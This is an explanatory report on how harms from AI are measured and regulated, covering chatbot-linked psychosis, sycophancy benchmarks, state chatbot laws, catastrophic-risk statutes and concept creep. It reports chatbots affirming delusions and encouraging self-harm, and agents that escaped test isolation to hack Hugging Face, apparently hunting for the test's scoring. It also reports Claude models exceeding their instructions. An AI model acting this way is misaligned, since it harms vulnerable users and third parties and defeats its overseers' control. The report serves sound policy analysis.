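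A rough name can prompt doctors to ask questions and companies to answer them, but it is no use for counting cases. If hospitals log every distressed chatbot user as a case of AI psychosis, nobody can tell whether psychosis is becoming more common. Torous adds that the stories of people who may really have become psychotic because of a chatbot get lost among the rest. Doctors can avoid this without a new diagnosis by recording a patient's illness and chatbot use separately. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest that doctors take a "technological history", asking patients which systems they use, for how long and how late at night, and whether they think the AI is sentient.

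### Counting rare conversations

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates that, in a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two, though some people may be in more than one group.

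OpenAI labelled conversations rather than diagnosing people, and outsiders could not check the labels. It also asked clinicians to grade the model's replies in sensitive conversations, and any two of them agreed 71% to 77% of the time. The clinicians were judging whether a reply was appropriate, so their agreement is little evidence of how accurately OpenAI identified users with signs of psychosis.

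Accuracy matters a great deal when the condition is rare. Suppose that 0.07% of users really do show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector catches 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99.9% of everyone else (its specificity). Among a million users, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of psychosis or mania | 630 | 70 | 700 |
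| No such signs | 999 | 998,301 | 999,300 |
| Total | 1,629 | 998,371 | 1,000,000 |

Only 630 of the 1,629 flags, or about 39%, are correct. The detector wrongly flags only one in a thousand people without signs, but there are so many people without signs that the wrong flags outnumber the correct ones. Counting every flag as a real case would also put the rate at 0.16%, more than double the true figure. Among 800 million users, the detector would wrongly flag about 800,000 people a week.

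These false alarms do little damage if the chatbot only suggests a break or mentions a helpline, but they could do a lot if the company calls the police.

Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT makes people ill, because everyone counted could have been ill already. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia. If it were equally common among ChatGPT's users, about 2.7 million of them would have it, nearly five times the 560,000 in OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania together.

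### Measuring reliance

Researchers have mostly measured emotional reliance by adapting older questionnaires. One study of extended ChatGPT use, by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, took a scale for emotional dependence on other people and applied it to the chatbot, the reverse of the study that turned a questionnaire about Facebook into one about friends. It also used a newer scale for problematic ChatGPT use. As with internet addiction scales, a high score may reflect either enthusiasm or real harm.

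It is also hard to tell whether relying on AI causes distress or results from it. Shunsen Huang and colleagues surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents twice. By their measure, 17% were dependent on AI in the first survey and 24% in the second. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. This suggests that unhappy teenagers turn to AI, although two surveys cannot rule out harm that takes longer to appear.

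Randomised trials can provide better evidence of harm if researchers randomise the exposure they want to study. In the MIT and OpenAI study, 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People who used ChatGPT more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how long to spend on it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The assigned topics had small, mixed effects. Compared with freely chosen topics, personal ones left people slightly lonelier but less dependent. Every participant used ChatGPT, so the trial could not show whether they would have been better off without it.

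In other experiments, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. The longest experiment lasted a week. JCOTS describes a trial of about 3,000 people in which those who received uncritical affirmation from an AI later found dealing with other people more of an effort and less satisfying. Both effects could occur in the same user, who might feel less lonely at first but become less willing to contact friends over time. No trial has yet lasted long enough to test this.

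### Testing models for flattery

Benchmarks don't require researchers to find and follow users. Most sycophancy benchmarks check whether a model gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees. On SycEval, a benchmark of mathematics and medical questions described by Au Yeung and colleagues, models did so in about 15% of cases. On EchoBench, which tests how models interpret medical images when the user is biased, even the best commercial model had a sycophancy rate of about 46%, and many specialised medical models exceeded 95%. The tests differ too much for these figures to show how sycophantic chatbots are in general. Both also use questions with known answers, and a person who feels chosen by God is unlikely to ask questions of that kind.

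In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), whose broad definition Nielsen and Osler criticise, Au Yeung and four colleagues present a test that resembles the press reports more closely. A simulated user becomes more delusional over 12 messages, and the researchers score whether the model confirms the delusion, helps with harmful requests and suggests getting help. Every model tested went along with the delusions and harmful requests to some degree. On average, models suggested help in only about 40% of the replies where it was appropriate, and larger models were no less likely to reinforce delusions. Models did worse when the user only hinted at the delusion.

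Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 ten-turn conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a worker with some degree of paranoia and another played the chatbot. Each side's paranoia increased the other's. This shows that such a feedback loop can occur between two programs, but the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, and the simulation involved no human beliefs.

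A twelve-message conversation is also very short. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* notes that users seem to drift into delusion over days or weeks, and argues for assessing how risk develops over a whole conversation. *The Psychogenic Machine* suggests that longer conversations are probably more harmful. That is plausible, since OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. But a longer conversation also gives a model more evidence that something is wrong.

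Real conversations are more informative, though harder to get. In a 2026 study, researchers analysed more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who said chatbots had seriously harmed them. When these people disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in almost 10%. When they expressed thoughts of violence towards others, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases. The researchers chose people who reported harm, so these percentages do not apply to ordinary users.

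### Lawsuits

The best-known lawsuits concern suicide rather than psychosis. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed, treated the app as a product, at least for claims about its design, and declined to rule at that stage that a chatbot's output is protected speech. This let Garcia's lawyers use the kind of product liability claims that the judge in Kaley's social media case had dismissed. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused Sewell's death.

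Adam Raine died in April 2025 at age 16, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. By November OpenAI faced five wrongful death suits. In each suit, the family has to show what caused one person's death.

State governments have mostly relied on older categories. According to JCOTS, Kentucky accuses Character.AI of hooking children with addictive design, Pennsylvania's medical board objects to a chatbot that presented itself as a psychiatrist, and Florida accuses OpenAI of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's clinical expertise. None of these claims requires a court to accept that AI psychosis exists.

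### Laws and bills

Legislators have been equally cautious about the label.

| Law or bill | Harm it names | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law (2025) | Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | Reasonable efforts to detect and respond to them; regular reminders that the chatbot is not human |
| Illinois's therapy law (2025) | Therapy without a licensed professional | No AI therapy; licensed therapists may use AI for support tasks |
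| California's SB 243 (2025) | Suicide, self-harm and sexual content for minors | A published crisis protocol; disclosure that users are talking to AI; break reminders for minors every three hours; annual reports to the state |
| Virginia's HB 635 (proposed 2026) | Self-harm, violence, sexual content and "mirroring" at the expense of safety | A crisis protocol for everyone; no companion chatbots capable of these harms for minors |
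| Virginia's SB 796 (proposed 2026) | Emotional dependence and mental health crises | Systems to detect and reduce dependence; crisis alerts; reports of deaths and psychiatric emergencies within 15 days |

New York passed its law as part of the state budget in May 2025, before OpenAI's estimates or the Danish study, so its legislators had little evidence beyond individual tragedies. In California, Garcia testified in favour of SB 243. Such testimony is strong evidence that a company needs a plan for suicidal users, whatever made them suicidal, but it would be much weaker support for a rule that assumed chatbots cause suicide. SB 243 also lets people sue if a violation harms them.

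The Illinois law needed even less evidence about chatbots because it extends a licensing rule, and a state does not normally have to prove that an unlicensed therapist has hurt anyone. But Rodrigo points out that bans on AI therapy in Illinois, Nevada and Tennessee don't cover general chatbots such as ChatGPT. The Human Line Project's founder estimates that only about 5% of the conversations in its collection that ended in delusion or psychosis began with someone seeking therapy.

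Laws that cover only companion chatbots may also miss much of the problem. JCOTS cites a British survey in which only 5% of people who used AI for emotional support used a product marketed for companionship. There is some evidence for regulating such products more strictly. In one study, companion chatbots responded appropriately to only 22% of simulated adolescent crises, compared with more than 80% for general-purpose chatbots. JCOTS nevertheless recommends covering all chatbots and exempting those with proven safeguards.

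By the end of July 2026, 16 states had passed chatbot laws, many of them modelled on California's. Reminders that a chatbot is not human are popular because regulators can easily check for them. Eric Lin, a psychiatrist who testified for Washington State's law, welcomed it partly as a chance to learn whether such measures work. The reminders seem least likely to help people who are already deluded, because a delusion by definition persists despite contrary evidence.

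Virginia's legislature sent both of its bills to JCOTS for study instead of passing them. JCOTS concluded in August 2026 that the evidence linking chatbots to emotional harm was mostly correlational, but it still recommended legislation. It argued that governments had waited too long for conclusive research on social media, and that companies would not release the necessary data unless a law made them. This is a good argument for incident reports and crisis protocols, which are fairly cheap and would produce better evidence, but it is less persuasive for rules that depend on measuring the harm.

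JCOTS also wants chatbots to have "limited sycophancy" by default. *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*, a Stanford brief by four researchers, recommends that lawmakers prevent "excessive" sycophancy. Neither sets a limit, and a regulator who measured sycophancy with SycEval would get very different results from one who used EchoBench.

Accurate measurement would matter even more under SB 796, which would require a company to try to notify emergency services within 24 hours if a user showed signs of a mental health crisis. A company that used the detector in the example above would be wrong about six in ten of the people it reported for psychosis or mania. The bill would also require companies to identify users who were becoming emotionally dependent, although there is no agreed cut-off for emotional dependence.

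## Catastrophic AI risk: regulating a harm in advance

Catastrophic AI risk is, roughly, the chance that an advanced AI system will cause mass death or damage on the scale of a major disaster, perhaps because someone uses it to make a weapon or because its developers lose control of it. California, New York and the EU have all passed laws about this risk, even though no such catastrophe had happened. Legislators who wrote chatbot laws could hear from grieving parents, but nobody could testify about a catastrophe caused by AI.

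### From thought experiment to statute

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design still cleverer machines. He wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), arguing that almost any goal would give such a machine a reason to acquire resources and to stop people from switching it off. Bostrom argued from premises about goals and intelligence and used no data about existing machines.

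Established institutions took up the concern about catastrophic AI risk in 2023. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In September Anthropic published a policy that tied its safety measures to what its models could do, and OpenAI followed in December. In November 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England acknowledging the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain also set up a public body, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), to test models.

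California's legislature passed a strict bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. A milder successor, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes SB 53 as the first American law on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. The law mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents.

### Nothing to count

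Years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence that the risk is low. ChatGPT is four years old. If the annual chance of a catastrophe, p, were constant, the probability of four years without one would be (1 − p)^4. This is below 5% only when p is above about 53%, so at the usual 95% confidence level, four such years rule out only an annual risk higher than that. A constant p assumes that the models of 2026 are no more dangerous than those of 2022. Any record we can examine will also show no extinction, because an extinction would leave nobody to examine it.

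Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe have had to rely on opinion. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and the median answer was a 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, spent months exchanging arguments. At the end, the median AI specialist still put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

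### What the laws mean by catastrophe

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Catastrophic risk | Originally critical harm, now catastrophic risk | Systemic risk |
| Size of the harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Originally 100 or more casualties or $1 billion, now as in California | A "significant impact" on the EU market, with no figure |
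| Likelihood | Foreseeable and material | Originally a probable consequence, now as in California | Actual or reasonably foreseeable effects |
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations, as a presumption |

The number of casualties is a cut-off like those in addiction questionnaires. It is more than 100 people in a California Assembly committee's analysis of an early draft of SB 53 and more than 50 in the Assembly analysis of a later draft, and neither number could be based on data about AI disasters.

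The rest of California's definition is narrower than it looks. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database of AI laws, the casualties or damage must arise from a single incident in which a model does one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
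- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Suppose a criminal directs a model step by step to shut down a chain of hospitals, and 60 patients die. The risk of such an attack appears to fall outside the definition. The harm is large enough, but a human supervised the attack, the model did as its user wished, and the attack involved no such weapon.

The statute requires both the casualties and one of the three kinds of conduct, but summaries can misstate this. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists them as alternatives. On that reading, a model that escaped its user's control would pose a catastrophic risk even if nobody could get hurt.

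New York's RAISE Act originally defined the harm differently. The threshold was 100 deaths or $1 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a massacre could be foreseeable and material without being probable. Legislators amended the act in March 2026, and it now uses California's definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York still requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

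The EU's definition of systemic risk is much broader. It covers risks that are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and that have a significant impact, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". Large-scale discrimination could qualify. Because the definition compares a model with the most advanced ones, a model could in principle stop posing a systemic risk when better ones appear, even if it is no safer than before.

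The European Commission's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, makes this more workable. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the act, but they may use other means, and Meta declined to sign. Signatories must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. They must also look for other systemic risks. The hospital attack would probably fall under the cyberattack risk, since the code covers models that help human attackers. The manipulation risk has no counterpart in California.

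### Computing power as a stand-in for danger

A law that applies before any harm has happened needs another way to decide whom it covers. The usual proxy is training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. A company can work it out before training starts, and outsiders can estimate it. SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings estimates that about five to eight companies qualify. New York's original act used a cost test instead of a revenue test, with a threshold of $100 million of computing per model. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, California's rule replaced that test.

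More compute usually produces a more capable model, and a more capable model can usually do more damage, but neither is always true. Developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less compute. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in September 2025 would take 1.25 × 10^25 two years later. It would be just as dangerous, but it would no longer be covered in California, and after another eight months it would fall below the EU's threshold too.

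Training compute also leaves out the computing a model uses while answering, which can make the model considerably more capable. A start-up with little revenue could build something dangerous while being subject only to the lighter duties. Conversely, a company could use 10^26 operations to train a mediocre model that poses no danger.

The EU can partly correct for models its compute threshold misclassifies. A company whose model is above the threshold can argue that it is not among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold so that the same rules apply. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

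Capability thresholds are tied more directly to the danger. A company decides in advance to add certain protections if a model can, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon. SB 53 requires large developers to describe such thresholds but lets the developers set and change them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, two of its three main threats.

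*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a charge by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, that Anthropic's latest policy abandons its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it cannot give adequate assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary flexibility. SB 53 does not forbid a company from weakening its plan, but a company that materially changes the plan must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

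### Testing what models can do

Most measurements in this field are of capabilities, because these can be measured before anyone gets hurt. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated cyberattack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then spent five months on a much harder simulation, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

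On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had compromised the new network without human help in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gave the totals as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The median cost for the newer model was $168. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer".

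This is strong evidence of a capability but weaker evidence of risk, which also depends on whether attackers can use the capability and whether defenders can stop them. The institute had switched off OpenAI's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. All the runs also used the same network. In tests by the security company Irregular, described in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges and none of the "Elite" ones.

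AISI said its results support OpenAI's own rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber risk. A company can still release a model with such a rating if it trusts its safeguards, as OpenAI did, so much depends on how good those safeguards are. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten against Astra would still have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky, which should lower that chance, but it is hard to say by how much.

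Tests can also become too easy to show the limit of what a model can do, since only failures suggest where that limit is. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, used 38 of its hardest software tasks to test Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and could not establish an upper bound on the model's abilities (METR, 2026). METR still thought the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly based on information from Anthropic.

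### Grading the company's homework

As tests become less informative, companies rely more on written arguments that a model is safe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions, meaning actions in pursuit of aims their developers did not intend, was "very low, but not fully negligible". The case in the August 2026 report rests on eight claims, such as that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Readers can challenge each claim separately, which is an advantage over a single overall score, but several of the claims are themselves judgements of likelihood.

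Outside reviewers have mostly accepted Anthropic's conclusions but criticised its reasons. METR (2026) examined the claim in Anthropic's February 2026 report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from models automating research. METR explains that most of Anthropic's autonomy tests no longer distinguished one model from another, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, in which it counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

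Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reached a similar verdict in a review for METR in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk from misalignment was low as of July, mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, there will be less reason to think the risk is low as the models become more capable, even if Anthropic's safety work gets no worse.

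The reviewers also depended on Anthropic. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Some examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. METR had much more access in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This time, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. As a result, outsiders can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's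 published conclusions.

SB 53 requires companies to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to use any. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. This ban may be the easiest part of the law to enforce, because a prosecutor can prove that a company hid something without proving how likely a disaster was.

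### The first recorded incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity test got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they accessed five customer datasets. California alleges in its complaint that about 700 agents took part and that the intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents had apparently been looking for the test's answers. METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

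Nobody died, and no public account suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion. The break-in is therefore very weak evidence of how bad such events can get, but much better evidence of how they can happen. Sceptics could previously dismiss an AI system slipping out of its developer's control as a thought experiment, but now it had happened, and there was an identifiable victim.

The politics changed quickly. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded urgent action. At a Senate hearing on "Rogue AI" in September, METR's president stressed the need for reliable facts about what people had observed AI systems doing (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

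Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. Its *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in a separate British evaluation, where internet access was deliberately enabled, Claude Mythos 5 exceeded its instructions in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

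Incidents can now be counted, but their rate depends almost entirely on the denominator. Nine runs in 43 is about one in five, and four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. The first rate comes from a hacking test with the safeguards off, so it exaggerates the danger in ordinary use. The second makes the danger look far too low, because most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone.

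California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. OpenAI says it has been tightening the isolation and monitoring of its tests, and that the July incident did not affect customer data or services.

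The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, the doctrine that lets a state stop interference with rights the whole community shares. Neither requires proof of catastrophic risk. The state wants court orders, restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

SB 53 might not have helped much, because legislators drafted its definition of a "critical safety incident" to capture disasters, and the first serious incident was a security breach. Most of the events in the definition involve death, injury or harm from an actual catastrophe. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but this counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI could argue that the agents were in a hacking test, and California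 could reply that the test was not designed to make them escape.

### Diversion, speculation and delay

Some researchers think the whole category does harm by drawing attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues responded to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They argued that the letter's imagined future distracted from what companies were already doing, including exploiting workers and concentrating power.

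Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in 2025, in experiments with 10,800 people. Reading about existential threats from AI made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias, and the immediate harms continued to worry them more. The experiments are good evidence about public opinion, but they don't show how lawmakers divide their time or foundations their money. California, at least, passed SB 53 and its law on companion chatbots within weeks of each other.

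In a 2024 essay, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then both at Princeton, argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no comparable past events and no accepted theory for calculating the risk. They prefer measures that would be useful however large the risk is, such as better defences against hacking, and warn that restricting who may build advanced models would concentrate power.

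Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues took the opposite view the same year in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. They warned that people might irreversibly lose control of autonomous systems, in which case proof of the harm would come only with the disaster itself, and that institutions would not be ready if governments waited until the danger was obvious.

The argument against waiting is strongest when there would be no second chance, and weaker for the events that SB 53 defines. Those events include an accident that seriously injures 51 people, and governments regularly tighten the rules after train crashes of that size. Supporters of the law can answer that a low threshold gives warning of something worse, and that publishing a safety plan costs a large company little.

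"Speculation" also describes some parts of the category better than others. The evidence on cyberattacks now includes repeated tests and real intrusions. The public evidence on biological weapons is thinner, though Amodei says Anthropic has seen worrying results in trials of how much its models help people in this area, and has blocked possible attempts at misuse. The claim that AI could end humanity still rests mainly on argument. Because a single term covers all three, campaigners can use evidence about cyberattacks to support claims about extinction, and sceptics can dismiss the risk of cyberattacks by attacking those claims.

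### Bans and bills in Congress

The most drastic federal proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw AI that far surpasses humans, pause the development of advanced AI, and prohibit systems with listed "precursor" traits. The precursor ban is meant to let a regulator act before anyone builds a superintelligence.

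It is hard to decide how early to intervene. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, complains in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026) that the ban would cover existing systems. Any broad list of warning signs risks doing the same in 2026. A list that included the ability to break into a hardened network unaided would cover GPT-6 Astra, and one that included evading a developer's controls would cover the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

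Whether covering today's best models is a defect depends on the bill's purpose. Sponsors who want to pause advanced AI may be content with that coverage. But a trait shared by future superintelligence and useful software can't distinguish between them, and a criminal or civil ban on that trait needs a justification based on what current systems do.

In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Legislators would need a cut-off here too, specifying what share of tasks, or what kind of task, turns assistance into self-improvement. One of Calvin's complaints, for example, is that Claude now "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks.

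In *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the AI policy publication Transformer compared the three main regulatory proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
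| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for models' unintended actions against third parties; power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

None of the three bills was law on 4 December 2026. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so sponsors will have to introduce them again. President Trump could also veto any that pass.

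Under SB 53, a company can release a model after publishing its own assessment, and the state must find a violation afterwards. The MONITOR Act would instead require approval before release, so uncertainty about a model's risk could delay the company. The regulator would need a standard for approval, and METR's reviews suggest that this would be hard to write, since METR could agree that the risk was low while finding the company's evidence for it inadequate.

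## When harm categories widen too far

Harm categories often widen past the cases people first had in mind, and some of this widening is justified. A ban on "precursor" traits of superintelligence, for example, could cover software that is already on sale. Psychologists call this process "concept creep" and have studied it for about a decade, mostly with older words such as "bullying" and "trauma".

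### Haslam's theory

*Concept Creep*, Nick Haslam's original article, uses six examples: abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice. Haslam argued that all six had spread to new kinds of cases and to milder ones. "Addiction", for instance, spread from drugs to gambling and gaming, and "prejudice" came to include unconscious bias as well as open bigotry.

Haslam suggested several causes for this widening. Western societies may have become more preoccupied with risk and vulnerability, and the rights movements of the 1960s made people less willing to tolerate mistreatment. Violence may also have declined, so people apply the old words to the milder cases that remain. Haslam also thought a liberal moral agenda played a part, because progressives put more weight on harm and most of the widening suits their aims.

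Surveys offer some support for the idea that sensitivity to harm is the common factor. Haslam and colleagues report that people who define bullying broadly also tend to define trauma, prejudice and mental disorder broadly. Broad definitions are more common among women, liberals and empathetic people. Age makes no difference, which counts against the stereotype of fragile young people. But these surveys compare people at one point in time, so they can't show that anyone's definition has changed.

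There is evidence that broadening a concept of harm has both good and bad effects. People with broader concepts of mental illness have more favourable attitudes to seeking help. *Have the concepts of ‘anxiety’ and ‘depression’ been normalized or pathologized?* (Xiao, Baes and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments suggesting that a broader concept of trauma leads people to judge trauma less severe and less important to society.

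### What the text archives show

Researchers use computers to search decades of text for changes in what words mean. One team analysed about 800,000 psychology abstracts from 1970 to 2018. "Addiction", "bullying", "harassment", "prejudice" and "trauma" all became more common, and some appeared in a wider range of contexts. "Addiction" became less associated with words for substances and more associated with words for behaviours such as gaming.

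Testing whether a word has spread to milder cases is harder. Xiao and colleagues took the five words on either side of each use of "anxiety" and "depression" in psychology abstracts and in a large collection of American books, magazines, newspapers and broadcasts. They scored these words using existing ratings of how unpleasant and how intense people find them, on a combined scale from 2 to 18, and averaged the scores for each year. They expected the surrounding words to have become milder, because an earlier study had found this for "trauma" in psychology abstracts.

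Instead, the words around both "anxiety" and "depression" became more severe in both collections, in large part because writers increasingly used "disorder" and "symptom" nearby and mentioned anxiety and depression together. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people now discuss both in more medical terms. They also point out that this could happen while the concepts spread to milder cases, because someone who calls ordinary worry a disorder uses a severe word for a mild experience. The method scores a word by the words that appear near it, which is only indirect evidence of what people use the word for. The same doubt applies to "trauma", whose score could fall simply because psychologists write more about recovery.

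A study of diagnoses avoids this problem by pooling research in which the same people were assessed under successive editions of the DSM from 1980 to 2013. It found no general trend toward more of these people qualifying for a diagnosis under later editions, as would be expected if the criteria had generally loosened. Some diagnoses expanded, though, including autism, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and some eating disorders. Haslam and colleagues suggest that psychiatry may have grown more by adding new disorders than by loosening old ones.

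There is fairly good evidence that harm words have spread to new kinds of case, but mixed evidence that they have spread to milder ones. *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024) reaches much the same conclusion about the text studies. Researchers have mostly tested words whose meanings they already suspected of widening, so nobody knows how typical those words are.

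### Blue dots and unethical experiments

Haslam's suggestion that concepts widen as serious harm declines can be tested by experiment. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people a series of dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each was blue. After the first 200 dots, those from the blue half of the range became rare for a randomly chosen group of participants. This group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while participants who saw a steady mix did not.

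The researchers found the same pattern when participants judged whether computer-generated faces were threatening and when they decided whether to approve proposals for scientific experiments.

| Judgement | Participants | Items each person judged | Share of items from the target category, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this dot blue? | 21 | 1,000 | 50%, then 6% |
| Is this face a threat? | 48 | 800 | 50%, then 6% |
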